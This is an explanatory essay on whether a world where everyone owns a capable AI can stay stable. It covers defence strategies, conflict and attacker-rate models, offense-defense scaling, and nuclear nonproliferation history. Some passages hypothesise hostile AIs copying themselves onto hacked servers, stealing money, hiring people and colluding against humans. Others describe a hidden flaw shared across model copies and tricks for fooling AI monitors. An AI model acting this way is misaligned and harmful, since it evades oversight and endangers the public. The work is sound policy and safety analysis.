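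Private ownership of AI is itself the proposed defence against manipulation. Buterin wants everyone to have an AI on their own device that is loyal to them and checks what they read. A person facing a brilliant manipulator would then have help from a slightly less capable AI. Small versions exist, such as the Taiwanese app Message Checker, which scans messages on the user's phone. Nobody knows how much weaker than the manipulator the AI can be and still help. Buterin concedes that getting everyone to use such tools quickly would be very difficult, and suggests starting with politicians, civil servants and programmers.

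The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that people build defences in time, even when they could. In the comments on Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), a LessWrong discussion of Buterin's essay, he asks where the AI is that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody built it beforehand. One example proves little, but the same question arises in all four domains. Buyers pay for defences that protect themselves, but many defences mostly protect other people. An air filter in a school also protects thousands of people who never enter the building.

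Buterin wants to "armor the sheep" instead of hunting all the wolves, a metaphor that works least well for physical attacks. Kokotajlo agrees that armour is better when people have the choice, but he points out that societies deal with murder by hunting murderers because giving everyone body armour isn't practical. He would choose between the two approaches case by case.

### One weak domain may be enough

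Barten and Martin's "single domain theorem" is that if attackers can win in just one domain, and that domain is enough to take over, good defences in the others don't matter. This is nearly true by definition, but easy to forget when reading a table with four rows. It also holds for attackers who only want to destroy.

In the "Swiss cheese" model, several imperfect layers of defence cover one another's holes. Suppose a biological attack has to get past three independent layers, and each stops 80% of attempts. Then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, so fewer than one attempt in a hundred succeeds. But after a hundred attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. Real layers are also not fully independent, since the same trick may defeat two of them. So if everyone owns a capable AI, the layers have to be very good, or something has to keep the number of serious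 attempts low.

Buterin has argued that the world can survive having one domain that favours attackers, because other domains can compensate. Cannons defeated castles, but it is not clear to him that warfare as a whole favours attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. The argument seems right for conquest, where an attacker has to succeed at every step in a series. But it doesn't apply to mass killing by disease, because even the best computer security doesn't protect people from a pathogen.

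Barten and Martin's most original point is that the law puts defensive AIs at a disadvantage. An attacker's AI can copy itself onto hacked servers, steal money and use it to hire people. A defensive AI belongs to somebody who has to obey the law. A security company's AI can protect its clients' machines but may have few rights on anyone else's. A police AI can act only inside its own territory and only after a crime. A military or secret service AI can operate abroad, but it risks starting a war. Defenders have advantages that partly make up for this, including legal access to money and staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities.

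Defense is hardest when an owner wants their AI to seize power. If an AI is acting against its owner's wishes, the owner can let the defenders shut it down. An ambitious owner would refuse, so the defenders may have to wait until the AI breaks a law, which could be too late. Among billions of owners, some will surely have this ambition. Governments could give defensive AI wider powers, but Barten and Martin note that such powers could be a threat themselves. They conclude that the balance is uncertain, and that a world of many AI owners may face an existential threat even if every AI obeys its owner.

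### Using the head start

Even good defences take time to build. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that society should accept that dangerous capabilities will spread, and use the delay before they do. A new capability is expensive at first, so only a few leading developers have it. As the cost falls, keeping it from everyone else requires increasingly intrusive controls. Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer", which defenders can use to find and strengthen weak points.

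The argument works only if defenders need less time than their head start gives them. Open-weight models trail by six or seven months on hacking tasks, which is plenty of time to repair a web browser that updates itself but far too little to refit the ventilation of a country's schools. Small computers take longer to catch up. In *d/acc*, Buterin guesses that laptops will be able to do what supercomputers could do five years earlier. But attackers don't need to wait that long if they can rent a larger machine.

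The head start also differs by danger. An AI that finds a software flaw can also help repair it, so AI speeds up defenders as well as attackers in hacking. The spread of hacking-capable models in 2026 tested this. But vaccine factories take years to build. A sensible government would therefore start on the slow defences before any AI has the capability they guard against, even though that is when funding is hardest to get.

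In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world roughly as electricity did, only as fast as companies and institutions can adapt. They want policy to aim at resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it, instead of nonproliferation, which tries to keep capable AI in few hands. Nonproliferation needs nearly every capable developer in the world to comply, and one leak can undo it. The few permitted developers also become single points of failure.

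Narayanan and Kapoor also think the model is often the wrong place for a safeguard. An AI that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud. The mail program and the browser can check the sender and the link, and they protect the user whichever AI wrote the text. A world where everyone owns a capable AI would need safeguards like these, which don't depend on who owns the AI.

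But resilience depends on people surviving the first failures and learning from them, which is how societies came to have fire brigades and virus scanners. This is possible with phishing and most other fraud, but it may not be with a pathogen that kills a large part of the population on its first release. The argument is also weak if AI starts improving itself much faster than institutions can adapt.

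Buterin takes that last problem seriously. The criticism he found most compelling came from people who expect human-level AI within about three years and superintelligence three years after that, which would be too soon to build all the defences he proposes. In *d/acc*, he therefore describes the regulation he would support if timelines were that short.

His first choice is legal liability, mainly for an AI's users but also for those who develop it or offer it as a service. More unusually, he would also hold liable the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over while causing a catastrophe. This would give companies a reason to secure easily hacked servers beforehand. Liability does little to deter users who are anonymous, poor or ready to die.

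If liability weren't enough, Buterin would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI processors would contain a chip that stops them unless it receives new signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one with no military ties. The signatures would work for every machine or for none, so no government could exempt itself. The scheme would not cover consumer computers.

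This fully counts as a strong constraint, and it was proposed by the best-known advocate of decentralized defence. He calls both measures "temporary stopgaps", which would give defence more time before laptops catch up.

How much time is enough depends partly on how fast AI can act in the physical world. Kokotajlo suspects that defenders whose AI was six months behind the most advanced one would lose, because the leader would think of an attack they hadn't thought of, or sabotage their preparations. Tom Davidson, another participant in the LessWrong discussion, replies that a takeover also needs physical infrastructure, which takes years to roll out, so a six-month delay seems fine.

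### Copying whatever works

Another argument relies on humans holding most resources and needs no special defences. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano supposes that an AI with its own aims controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. The researcher Jessica Taylor had argued that humans should then end up with about 99% of the influence over the future. If humans are divided into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, then by symmetry each of the 100 players should expect 1% of the influence.

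The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In some two-player games, an extra move can never hurt. If the second player in such a game had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any move, then pretend to be second and use the same strategy. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. Christiano's looser assumption is that whatever a hostile AI could do to gain lasting influence, a group of humans with similar resources could do as well.

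The same reasoning applies to malicious owners. If one owner in a million wants to rule the world, and all owners have similar AI and resources, the others can copy anything that works. The would-be rulers should end up with around a millionth of total resources. In practice, resources are very unequal, so the argument also requires the well-meaning majority to hold most of the computing power.

Christiano treats making the assumption true as a goal for research rather than taking it for granted. It fails if people can't build AI that serves them as well as the hostile AI serves itself. He has also pointed out that people who care less about the distant future than their rivals will end up with a smaller share of it, and that some may hand their resources to a badly chosen AI because it seemed a good idea at the time. Similarly, an obedient AI may act on its owner's mistakes.

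Taylor's argument has a larger gap when applied to lasting peace, because it is about dividing a fixed total, and war can shrink the total. If one owner uses an AI to get rich, a million others can do the same, so imitation limits what an ambitious owner can gain. But imitation does nothing to stop an owner who releases a pathogen, since copying that strategy would only cause more harm.

Copying a strategy also takes time, and latecomers fall ever further behind if AI improves faster than exponentially. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin said the worst case is a sudden leap, such as a new algorithm or a breakthrough in nanotechnology. Whoever found it first could use it at once to find the next ones, and the others would never get the chance to copy anything.

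Separately owned AIs may also be less independent than they look. Abram Demski, commenting on Buterin's essay, argues that even hundreds of leading AI companies would train their models by similar methods on similar data. If a widely used model had a hidden flaw, millions of private copies would share it, and the defenders' copies would fail at the same time as everyone else's. Lukas Finnveden adds that several AIs with their own aims might cooperate against humans and divide the gains. Another commenter thinks one such AI might do better by allying with humans against the rest.

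In *Gaming the Future*, Mark Miller, Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann emphasise cooperation more than rivalry. They imagine a civilisation in which many people and AIs with different goals deal with one another by consent because each side gains. The participants need rules against force and fraud, and computer systems that can enforce them, but they don't have to agree on what is good. Miller has long worked on programs that hold only the permissions their task requires, so that a hostile program could damage only the few things it had been allowed to access. Contracts written as software could let strangers trade without trusting each other or a central authority.

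This picture is attractive to owners who want wealth or comfort, as most people do. It depends on trade being more profitable than theft, which requires effective security, and on the parties staying roughly comparable. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter on Buterin's essay, argues that ordinary humans could neither enforce an agreement with a superintelligence nor check that it was genuine. The prospect of trade also wouldn't deter somebody who wants everyone dead.

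Barten and Martin consider an economic version of balance, in which trustworthy AIs take the jobs and markets that a hostile AI could otherwise use to support itself. They are not convinced this would work, because a hostile AI could still profit from theft, where law-abiding AIs would not compete with it. It might also need very little money.

### Why few owners could be worse

Supporters of wide ownership need to show only that it is safer than concentrated control of AI. Rulers have always depended on other people. A president who orders an illegal seizure of power needs soldiers who will shoot and officials who will carry out the decrees, and many coups have failed because too few of them obeyed. An AI that did this work and obeyed one person would remove that check. It could also read every message and watch every camera, leaving an opposition nowhere to organise. Such a regime might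 last far longer than any before it, because it wouldn't need its subjects' cooperation.

Buterin told 80,000 Hours that he takes the danger of concentrated power as seriously as the danger that AI will kill everyone. If people try to prevent extinction by putting all the power into one organisation, they may create a Big Brother that nobody can escape. In *My response to AI 2027*, he adds that a single dominant AI would be dangerous even in good hands, because nobody else could resist it if it turned out to have the wrong aims.

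Kokotajlo, his main opponent in that debate, agrees that building one dominant AI is not the only path forward, and that hostility to open models is becoming riskier. He would prefer that governments jointly regulate the development of human-level AI, an arrangement he compares to the UN Security Council. Noah Weinberger, a political science student, replied that the Council's five permanent members each hold a veto and that two of them, the United States and China, are racing each other to build human-level AI.

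Concentrated power may still be the lesser danger where attack is easy and defence is impossible. If billions of people could each make a weapon that nobody can stop, somebody would need the power to keep that capability from spreading. People who accept this sometimes add that life under a few rulers could be quite good, because AI might make goods so plentiful that the rulers could keep everybody comfortable for a tiny share of their wealth, even if only some of them cared to. But everyone else would still depend on the kindness of the rulers and their successors.

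Whether wide or concentrated ownership of AI is better depends on how likely and how bad the danger from each is. Suppose that wide ownership leads to devastation with probability *p*, that concentration leads to permanent tyranny with probability *q*, and that tyranny is *t* times as bad as devastation. If each arrangement completely removes the other's danger, concentration is better when *p* > *tq*. If *q* is 20% and tyranny is half as bad as devastation, concentration is better when *p* is above 10%. Nobody has measured either probability. Someone who expects Buterin's defences to work will put *p* well below 10%, while someone who expects a cheap, unstoppable pathogen will put it close to 1.

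Each arrangement would still carry some of the other's danger. A dominant government can start a devastating war, and wide ownership can end in tyranny if one owner becomes far more powerful than the rest. Some measures, such as checks on DNA orders, reduce *p* without raising *q* much.

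## Mathematical models of many armed actors

The risk that universal AI ownership ends in devastation depends on quantities such as how much attackers gain from fighting, how many owners attack, and how much safer defenders become by spending more. Economists and security researchers have modelled all of these, but nobody has fitted the models to data on privately owned AI. The models are more useful for identifying what a lasting peace would depend on than for predicting whether there will be one.

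### Producing or fighting

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, the economist Hirshleifer (1995) asks when people can live without a ruler. He defines anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above, and regards it as a fragile order, not as chaos. Each participant splits its effort between producing with the resources it holds and fighting to keep them or take more. His examples in a later book version (2009) include gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago, miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush, and male elephant seals.

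A contest function gives the outcome of the fighting. If two participants put in fighting efforts *F*₁ and *F*₂, they end up with shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the resources, where

*p*₁/*p*₂ = (*F*₁/*F*₂)ᵐ

The exponent *m* is the decisiveness parameter. A side that puts in twice its rival's effort wins 1.4 times its rival's share if *m* is 0.5, twice the share if *m* is 1, and eight times the share if *m* is 3. Hirshleifer concludes that anarchy lasts only if *m* is low enough for the returns to fighting to diminish strongly, and if incomes stay above the minimum participants need to survive.

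Decisiveness has to be low because winners can use what they have won to fight harder. If two owners always spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting and one gains a lead, that lead shrinks when *m* is below 1 and grows when *m* is above 1. With *m* = 0.5, a lead of 2 to 1 shrinks to 1.41 in the next round, then to 1.19 and 1.09, and the two are soon equal again. With *m* = 1.5, the same lead grows to 2.8, 4.8 and 10.4, until one owner has everything.

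The minimum income matters because fighting uses up resources even when nobody gains ground. Suppose *N* equal owners would each earn 100 a year if nobody fought. Each owner spends a fraction *f* of its resources on fighting, and chooses *f* to maximise its own long-run income given what the others do. For *m* below 1, this simple version of the model gives *f* = *m*(*N* − 1)/(*N* − *m*), which leaves each owner with the following income.

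| Decisiveness *m* | Income with two owners | Income with billions of owners |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 89 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 67 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 10 |

If an owner needs 30 a year to survive, anarchy fails at *m* = 0.9, even though a chance lead would still shrink. With billions of owners, *f* is almost exactly *m*, so *m* has to be below 0.7 for owners to survive.

Decisiveness therefore matters far more than the number of owners. But lasting anarchy can still be miserable. At *m* = 0.5, billions of owners would indefinitely spend half their resources on holding one another off.

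When anarchy breaks down, Hirshleifer expects either a formless state he calls "amorphy" or a more organised system such as a hierarchy. Herd's first-strike argument is an extreme case of this breakdown, because decisiveness is about as high as it can be when the first attacker always wins.

Hirshleifer treats each participant as a single actor. *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken, 2006) models groups whose members decide separately how hard to fight. A member who fights bears the cost personally but shares the gains with the group, so members hold back. In this model, fighting and production can coexist even when decisiveness is above one and the income requirement is strict, although the balance gets easier to upset as decisiveness or the cost of fighting rises. Human soldiers have this reason to hold back, but a thousand copies of an AI that all obey one owner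 presumably would not. In this respect, universal ownership looks more like Hirshleifer's fragile case.

This simple version of the contest model leaves out destruction. Whatever one participant loses another gains, and all of them want income, so the model doesn't cover an owner who would rather destroy resources than take them. It also leaves out police and courts, which already make theft a poor way for most people to earn a living. The model therefore applies best to owners who want wealth or power, in places the law doesn't reach.

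### Rare attackers

For owners who want destruction, a simple count is more informative than a model of incentives:

expected catastrophes a year = *N* × *a* × *s* × (1 − *d*)

Here *N* is the number of owners, *a* is the share who attempt mass destruction in a given year, *s* is the share of attempts that would succeed if nobody defended, and *d* is the share of those that defenders stop.

The inputs in this example are invented. Let *N* be 8 billion, *a* one in 100 million and *s* 0.1. Then 80 people try each year, and without defence 8 of them succeed. A risk of about 1% a century allows one catastrophe in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 a year. Since 8/0.0001 is 80,000, defenders can miss only 1 in 80,000 attempts that would otherwise succeed. If each layer of defence independently stopped 80% of these attempts, defenders would need about seven layers (5⁷ = 78,125).

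Because the inputs multiply, improving any one of them means the others don't have to be as good. If something outside the AI, such as a missing material, cut *s* from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000, defenders could miss 1 attempt in 80. Letting only one person in a thousand own a capable AI would have the same effect, but only if would-be attackers were no better than anyone else at getting one. The inputs also affect each other. More people will probably attempt an attack if it looks likely to succeed, so a rise in *s* could also raise *a*.

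Turning a yearly average into a risk per century requires a further assumption, that attempts succeed or fail independently. Suppose defenders stop 99.9% of otherwise successful attempts. If their failures are independent, there will be an average of 0.008 catastrophes a year and a 55% chance of at least one in a century. Now suppose everyone relies on the same defence, which works perfectly in 999 years out of a thousand and fails completely in the remaining one. The average is the same, but the chance of any catastrophe in a century falls to about 10%. However, the bad year would bring roughly eight catastrophes together, and the world might not recover from them even if it could recover from eight spread over a millennium.

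Copying raises the expected number of successes. If each success leads on average to *r* more, because other people learn the method, the expected number is multiplied by 1/(1 − *r*), which is 2 when *r* is 0.5 and 10 when *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the expected number grows without limit.

Learning from failure can reduce risk as much as copying increases it. Suppose there is no defence at first, so 8 attacks a year succeed, but society halves the rate of successful attacks after each one. Then only nine or ten attacks succeed in the first century instead of 800. If one success in a thousand is catastrophic and the rest are small, the risk of a catastrophe in that century is about 1%, which meets the target even without any initial defence. This calculation illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience, and it assumes that society can learn something about large failures from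 small ones.

Past attacks may not teach much about catastrophic ones. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary monograph by two US Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, models attackers with different aims. Most want profit and choose soft targets. The few who want maximum harm attack something everybody depends on, and they cause no incidents before that attack. The record of past attacks therefore comes mostly from people who would never attempt a catastrophe, and collecting more of it doesn't help.

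Nagaraj and Lee also show that a shared system becomes more attractive to attackers as more people use it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that attacking a single rich victim yields $1 million, while attacking a popular AI model costs $9 million more but yields $10 per user. The popular model is then the better target once it has more than a million users. If billions of people ran copies of a few open-weight models, attackers would have a strong incentive to look for the hidden flaw that Demski worries those copies might share.

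### When both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that in many kinds of conflict, increasing both sides' spending in proportion first helps the attacker and later the defender. The offense-defense balance in these conflicts would therefore depend on how much both sides spend, instead of being a fixed ratio.

Their clearest example is the zero-day, a software flaw that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a program has *V* flaws and each unit of effort finds one of them at random. If the attacker spends *A* and the defender *D*, neither more than *V*, the expected number of zero-days is

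*A* × (*V* − *D*)/*V*

The attacker's number of zero-days is the number of flaws it finds multiplied by the share that the defender has missed. With 100 flaws and an effort of 10 on each side, the attacker has 9 zero-days. This rises to 25 at an effort of 50 each, then falls to 9 at 90 and none at 100. When effort is low, the two sides mostly find different flaws. As effort increases, the defender finds nearly all of them, so the attacker has few left to use.

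Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides discover flaws independently, that finding the last flaw is as easy as finding the first, and that nobody adds new flaws. They report that relaxing the first two assumptions doesn't change the basic pattern. It helps the defender if both sides tend to find the same flaws, and universal ownership may make this more likely because attackers and defenders could be running the same model. New flaws are a bigger problem, because defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers add them, and AI also helps programmers write more code. The formula also leaves out the time users take to install fixes.

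Land war has a similar pattern. Suppose an attacker can strike at any of ten points on a border and can fit at most one unit of force at each. At each point, only the force beyond twice the defender's strength gets through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come and spreads out evenly. With one unit on each side, the attacker sends everything to one point, where it meets a tenth of a unit, and 0.8 units get through. With two or three units on each side, 1.2 get through. With four, 0.8 get through, and with five, none do, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker can't fit more than one unit at any of them.

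Four conditions together are enough to produce the pattern:

- a defender who fully covers a weak point can hold it;
- with enough investment, the defender can fully cover all of them;
- at some lower level of investment, the attacker can exploit gaps; and
- an attack succeeds overall if it succeeds at one point, and fails if it fails at all of them.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, each interceptor hits with probability *P*, and each surviving missile hits the ship with probability *Q*, then *A* missiles score an average of *Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*) hits. With *P* = 0.8 and *Q* = 0.5, ten missiles against ten interceptors score one hit, and a thousand against a thousand score a hundred, so more spending on both sides helps the attacker. The ship can't solve this by surrounding itself with a solid wall of interceptors,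 because they would get in one another's way.

Garfinkel and Dafoe are unsure whether large drone swarms will favour attack or defence. Defending drones can hover, coordinate, and take on several attackers in turn, so they might be able to fill the air around a target in a way that missiles can't. If not, swarms will favour attack however large they grow.

They leave pathogens and phishing to future work, but their conditions suggest an answer for pathogens. Defenders cannot vaccinate against every possible pathogen, because there are far too many. Cleaning indoor air, as Buterin proposes, might come closer to full coverage, but every school and bus would then be a weak point that defenders had to cover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity, and that AI may increase it. If biology has a phase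 that favours defence, it is probably a long way off. Phishing seems unlikely to reach such a phase unless software checks the messages, because people who have learned to spot one trick still fall for others.

A greater advantage for attackers doesn't always leave states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a strong advantage, because a few weapons can then deter an attack. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because deterrence takes heavy spending and wars are large. If attack has a very strong advantage, war is likely but shorter and cheaper. A world that moved slowly from easy defence to easy attack would therefore be worst off partway through the change. The improvement once attack becomes very easy depends on wars being fought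 for conquest, in which the winner wants something left to rule, so it would not apply to an attack with a plague.

### Will cheap models catch up?

Private owners mostly have cheaper models than governments and big companies. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that this will matter less and less. They compare leading developers, who increase their spending exponentially, with "meek" ones, who spend the same amount every year but still benefit from better chips and training methods. The measure is loss, roughly how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text. The part of the loss that training can remove falls as a power of the computing used, so each further multiplication of computing achieves less. If *C* is computing adjusted for better chips and methods, the gap between the two is

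Δ*L* = *A* × *C*ₘₑₑₖ^(−α) − *A* × *C*ₗₑₐ𝒹ₑᵣ^(−α)

where *A* and α are constants.

Suppose both developers start with the same removable loss, set at 1, and α is 0.15. The meek developer's adjusted computing grows fourfold each year and the leader's grows sixteenfold. The gap in removable loss widens to 0.25 in about three years, then narrows to 0.11 after ten years and 0.02 after twenty. These growth rates are invented, but any such gap widens before it narrows, and it can take many years to close.

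*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same MIT group, shows that the conclusion depends on how ability is measured. The paper proves that cheap models eventually catch up on any measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. On measures without a ceiling, assuming fairly regular growth, cheap models catch up only if ability grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power, which is extremely slow.

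Two models' success rates on short tasks can converge while the gap between the lengths of task they can handle widens. Suppose a cheap model makes a mistake in 1% of steps and an expensive one in 0.1%. On a ten-step task, they succeed 90% and 99% of the time. The longest tasks they have an even chance of completing are 69 and 693 steps. If both then make a tenth as many mistakes, their success rates on the ten-step task become nearly equal, at 99% and 99.9%. But the longest tasks are now 693 and 6,931 steps, so the expensive model's lead in length has grown tenfold.

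In chess, for example, the best engines are still improving, but a budget smartphone can already beat the world champion, so the extra strength doesn't help somebody who only wants to beat humans.

Some dangerous abilities have a ceiling. For example, once a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, a better model adds little. Fogelson and colleagues expect cheap models to reach such abilities eventually, and expect restrictions on advanced chips to delay this but not prevent it. There may be no ceiling on how many targets an AI can attack, how quickly it exploits a flaw, or how well it adapts to an active defender. If so, large organisations would keep their lead in those abilities.

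This combination is awkward for stability because a rich defender's lead helps most where speed and volume decide the outcome, as in computer networks, and least where the attacker needs to succeed only once. In the rare-attacker formula, *s* would rise for everyone, while the defenders' extra computing would help only if they could use it to raise *d*.

Fogelson and colleagues warn that the spread of an ability doesn't by itself show whether attackers or defenders gain. Finding flaws and repairing them are different skills, and the outcome depends on how good models are at both. They also assume that improvements in chips and methods reach everybody. If leading companies kept more of their methods secret, cheap models would catch up more slowly.

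### Races in which attack and defence grow together

Several recent models let attackers and defenders keep improving, since neither side makes one investment and then stops. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) follows each software flaw from the day it appears until somebody repairs it. The defender takes time to discover the flaw and then adds it to a repair queue. Meanwhile attackers find it, and each active attacker draws in others, as happens when people share a method. Attackers leave once they have exploited the flaw.

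If each attacker attracts another at rate λ and attackers finish and leave at rate θ, their number tends to grow at rate λ − θ. The expected number of break-ins per flaw is finite only if this growth rate is lower than both the defender's rate of discovery and the spare repair capacity (the rate at which the defender can repair flaws minus the rate at which new ones arrive). Otherwise, most flaws would still lead to few break-ins, but the rare ones that stay open for a very long time would attract enough attackers to make the average infinite.

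Cosandal and colleagues found that equal improvements on both sides can push a safe system over this line. Suppose, using invented weekly rates, that λ is 1 and θ is 0.8, so attackers grow at 0.2. The defender discovers flaws at a rate of 0.5 and has spare repair capacity of 1 (10 repairs against 9 new flaws), so the system is safe. Now AI doubles λ, the discovery rate and the repair rate, while θ and the number of new flaws stay the same. Spare repair capacity rises from 1 to 11. But attackers now grow at 1.2, which exceeds the defender's discovery rate of 1, so the expected number of break-ins becomes infinite. The money spent on faster repairs was mostly wasted. For a fixed total of discovery and repair rates, the defender does best by making the discovery rate equal to the spare repair capacity.

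The expected total is infinite only if interest in a flaw grows without limit. Cosandal and colleagues also study a version in which attackers attract fewer others over time, and there the total stays finite. Real attackers lose interest in old flaws, so the line between safe and unsafe is probably less sharp than the first version implies. In either version, a defender with a fast repair team can still lose because it finds flaws too slowly.

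A defender's spending can also encourage the attacker to spend more. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) describes one attacker and one defender who both invest in AI. Some of the attacker's AI works by making the defender's AI less effective. The more AI the defender has installed, the more there is for the attacker to undermine, so each extra dollar spent on attack becomes more valuable. For example, a cheap general trick for fooling AI guards is hardly worth developing until many people use such guards. Defence is still useful, but a defender who assumes the attacker's budget will stay the same will overestimate what the next purchase achieves.

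Nagaraj and Lee distinguish between defences that have to keep up with the attacker and defences that last. Detection has to keep up, since a monitor that catches today's attacks will miss next year's. Prevention lasts if it removes the opportunity for attack, for instance by deleting a destructive tool or revoking a password. Suppose detection costs 1 a year today, its cost grows at the rate *g* as attackers improve, and the defender discounts future costs at 5% a year. The total cost in today's terms is 1/(0.05 − *g*), which is 20 if attackers don't improve, 100 if *g* is 4%, and unlimited if it is 5% or more. A one-off act of prevention costs the same whatever *g* is. This contrast would be much weaker if AI made detection cheaper as quickly as it made attackers better.

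In another part of the model, the outcome depends on how fast defenders remove opportunities for attack compared with how fast attackers create new ones. The danger dies away on one side of a threshold and grows without limit on the other. Two worlds that are almost equally dangerous at first can therefore end up very different, and delaying prevention could put a world on the wrong side of the threshold. Prevention also discourages attackers from investing, because they have less to gain.

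Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only prevention reduces the risk of an irreversible disaster, largely because they assume that nobody can intercept an irreversible action through review. That assumption is reasonable for a payment that settles in a millisecond, but a person building a biological weapon needs weeks or months, during which neighbours, suppliers or police might notice. Prevention still matters when everyone owns a capable AI. Nobody can delete an ability from every private copy of a model, so lasting prevention would have to remove something else the attacker needs, such as the software flaw they would exploit or the material for a weapon.

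## How control of materials held back nuclear weapons and pathogens

Nine states have nuclear weapons, 81 years after the first one exploded, and no one is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA. Control of materials explains much of the nuclear record but less of the biological one, because pathogens can multiply and are easier to obtain than enriched uranium.

### Uranium, plutonium and the treaty

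A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, and bomb designers want about 90%. Enrichment is slow because the isotopes are chemically almost identical and differ in mass by just over 1%. Plutonium is made in reactors and has to be extracted from intensely radioactive spent fuel. According to Stephen Schwartz's *Atomic Audit* (1998), over four-fifths of the money for the American wartime bomb project went on the plants that made these materials, and about 4% went on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

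Knowledge was a much smaller obstacle than materials. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. Within three years they had a credible plutonium design. Libya later bought a warhead design and thousands of centrifuge parts from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but it was still far from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb when it gave up in 2003. Bostrom's imagined bomb of glass, metal and a battery is frightening because its materials are easy to get.

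The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, uses the bottleneck. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate disarmament. The other members renounced weapons in return for help with civil nuclear power, and agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. Its inspectors weigh and sample the material, compare their measurements with the operator's records, seal containers and film storerooms. The agency estimates that a first bomb could take 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. It tries to detect the loss of that much material before anyone can turn it into a weapon.

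These safeguards only raise an alarm, and other states have to act on it. Measurement is also imperfect. If a plant separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% error is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Iraq was able to hide an enrichment programme while in the treaty because inspectors before 1991 mostly visited sites that governments had declared. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

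Even so, far fewer states have the bomb than people expected. In March 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. In 1975 there were seven at most, counting Israel, which has never confirmed its weapons, and India, which had tested a device the year before. South Africa later built six bombs and dismantled them. Kennedy was describing what might happen if diplomacy failed, so he was also arguing for the agreements that followed.

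Scarce material is only part of the reason so few states have nuclear weapons. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan had the industry to go further than they did, and they stopped partly because of American protection and pressure. Pakistan and North Korea built the bomb despite being poor. The difficulty of getting material mostly gave diplomats more time to deal with states, but it has been a nearly absolute barrier for private groups, which lack the land, money and years of secrecy that an enrichment plant requires. No private group is known to have stolen enough material for a bomb.

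### Would more nuclear states be safer?

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that the slow spread of nuclear weapons would make the world more peaceful. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), he argued that states start wars when they expect to win with bearable losses, and that nuclear weapons make the losses from a serious war both terrible and obvious. An attacker can't be sure of destroying every enemy warhead, and even one or two surviving warheads could destroy its largest cities. Waltz concluded that a small arsenal is enough to deter an attack, and that a weak state that has one no longer needs to fear invasion.

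Scott Sagan doubted that the organisations in charge of nuclear weapons would keep their missiles hidden and safe from accidents, as a rational state would. An army may prefer to strike a rival before the rival has a bomb, neglect the dull work of protecting its own missiles, or conceal its mistakes. Sagan expected these problems to be worse in new nuclear states where civilians have little control over the army.

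For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan searched American military records for accidents and false alarms. Several happened during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

- A guard at an airfield in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, which was probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin the wrong alarm rang, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear missiles, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.
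- Radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba heading for Tampa, Florida. Somebody had been running a test tape that simulated an attack just as a satellite came over the horizon.
- The Air Force launched a long-range missile from California on a scheduled test, although it had just fitted other missiles at the same base with nuclear warheads. A Soviet observer might have taken the launch for the start of an attack.

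The first two false alarms came from equipment meant to make the country safer. Sagan drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that accidents are inevitable in systems that have parts interacting in complicated ways and leave little time to correct an error. Extra alarms and backups can add new ways for such a system to fail.

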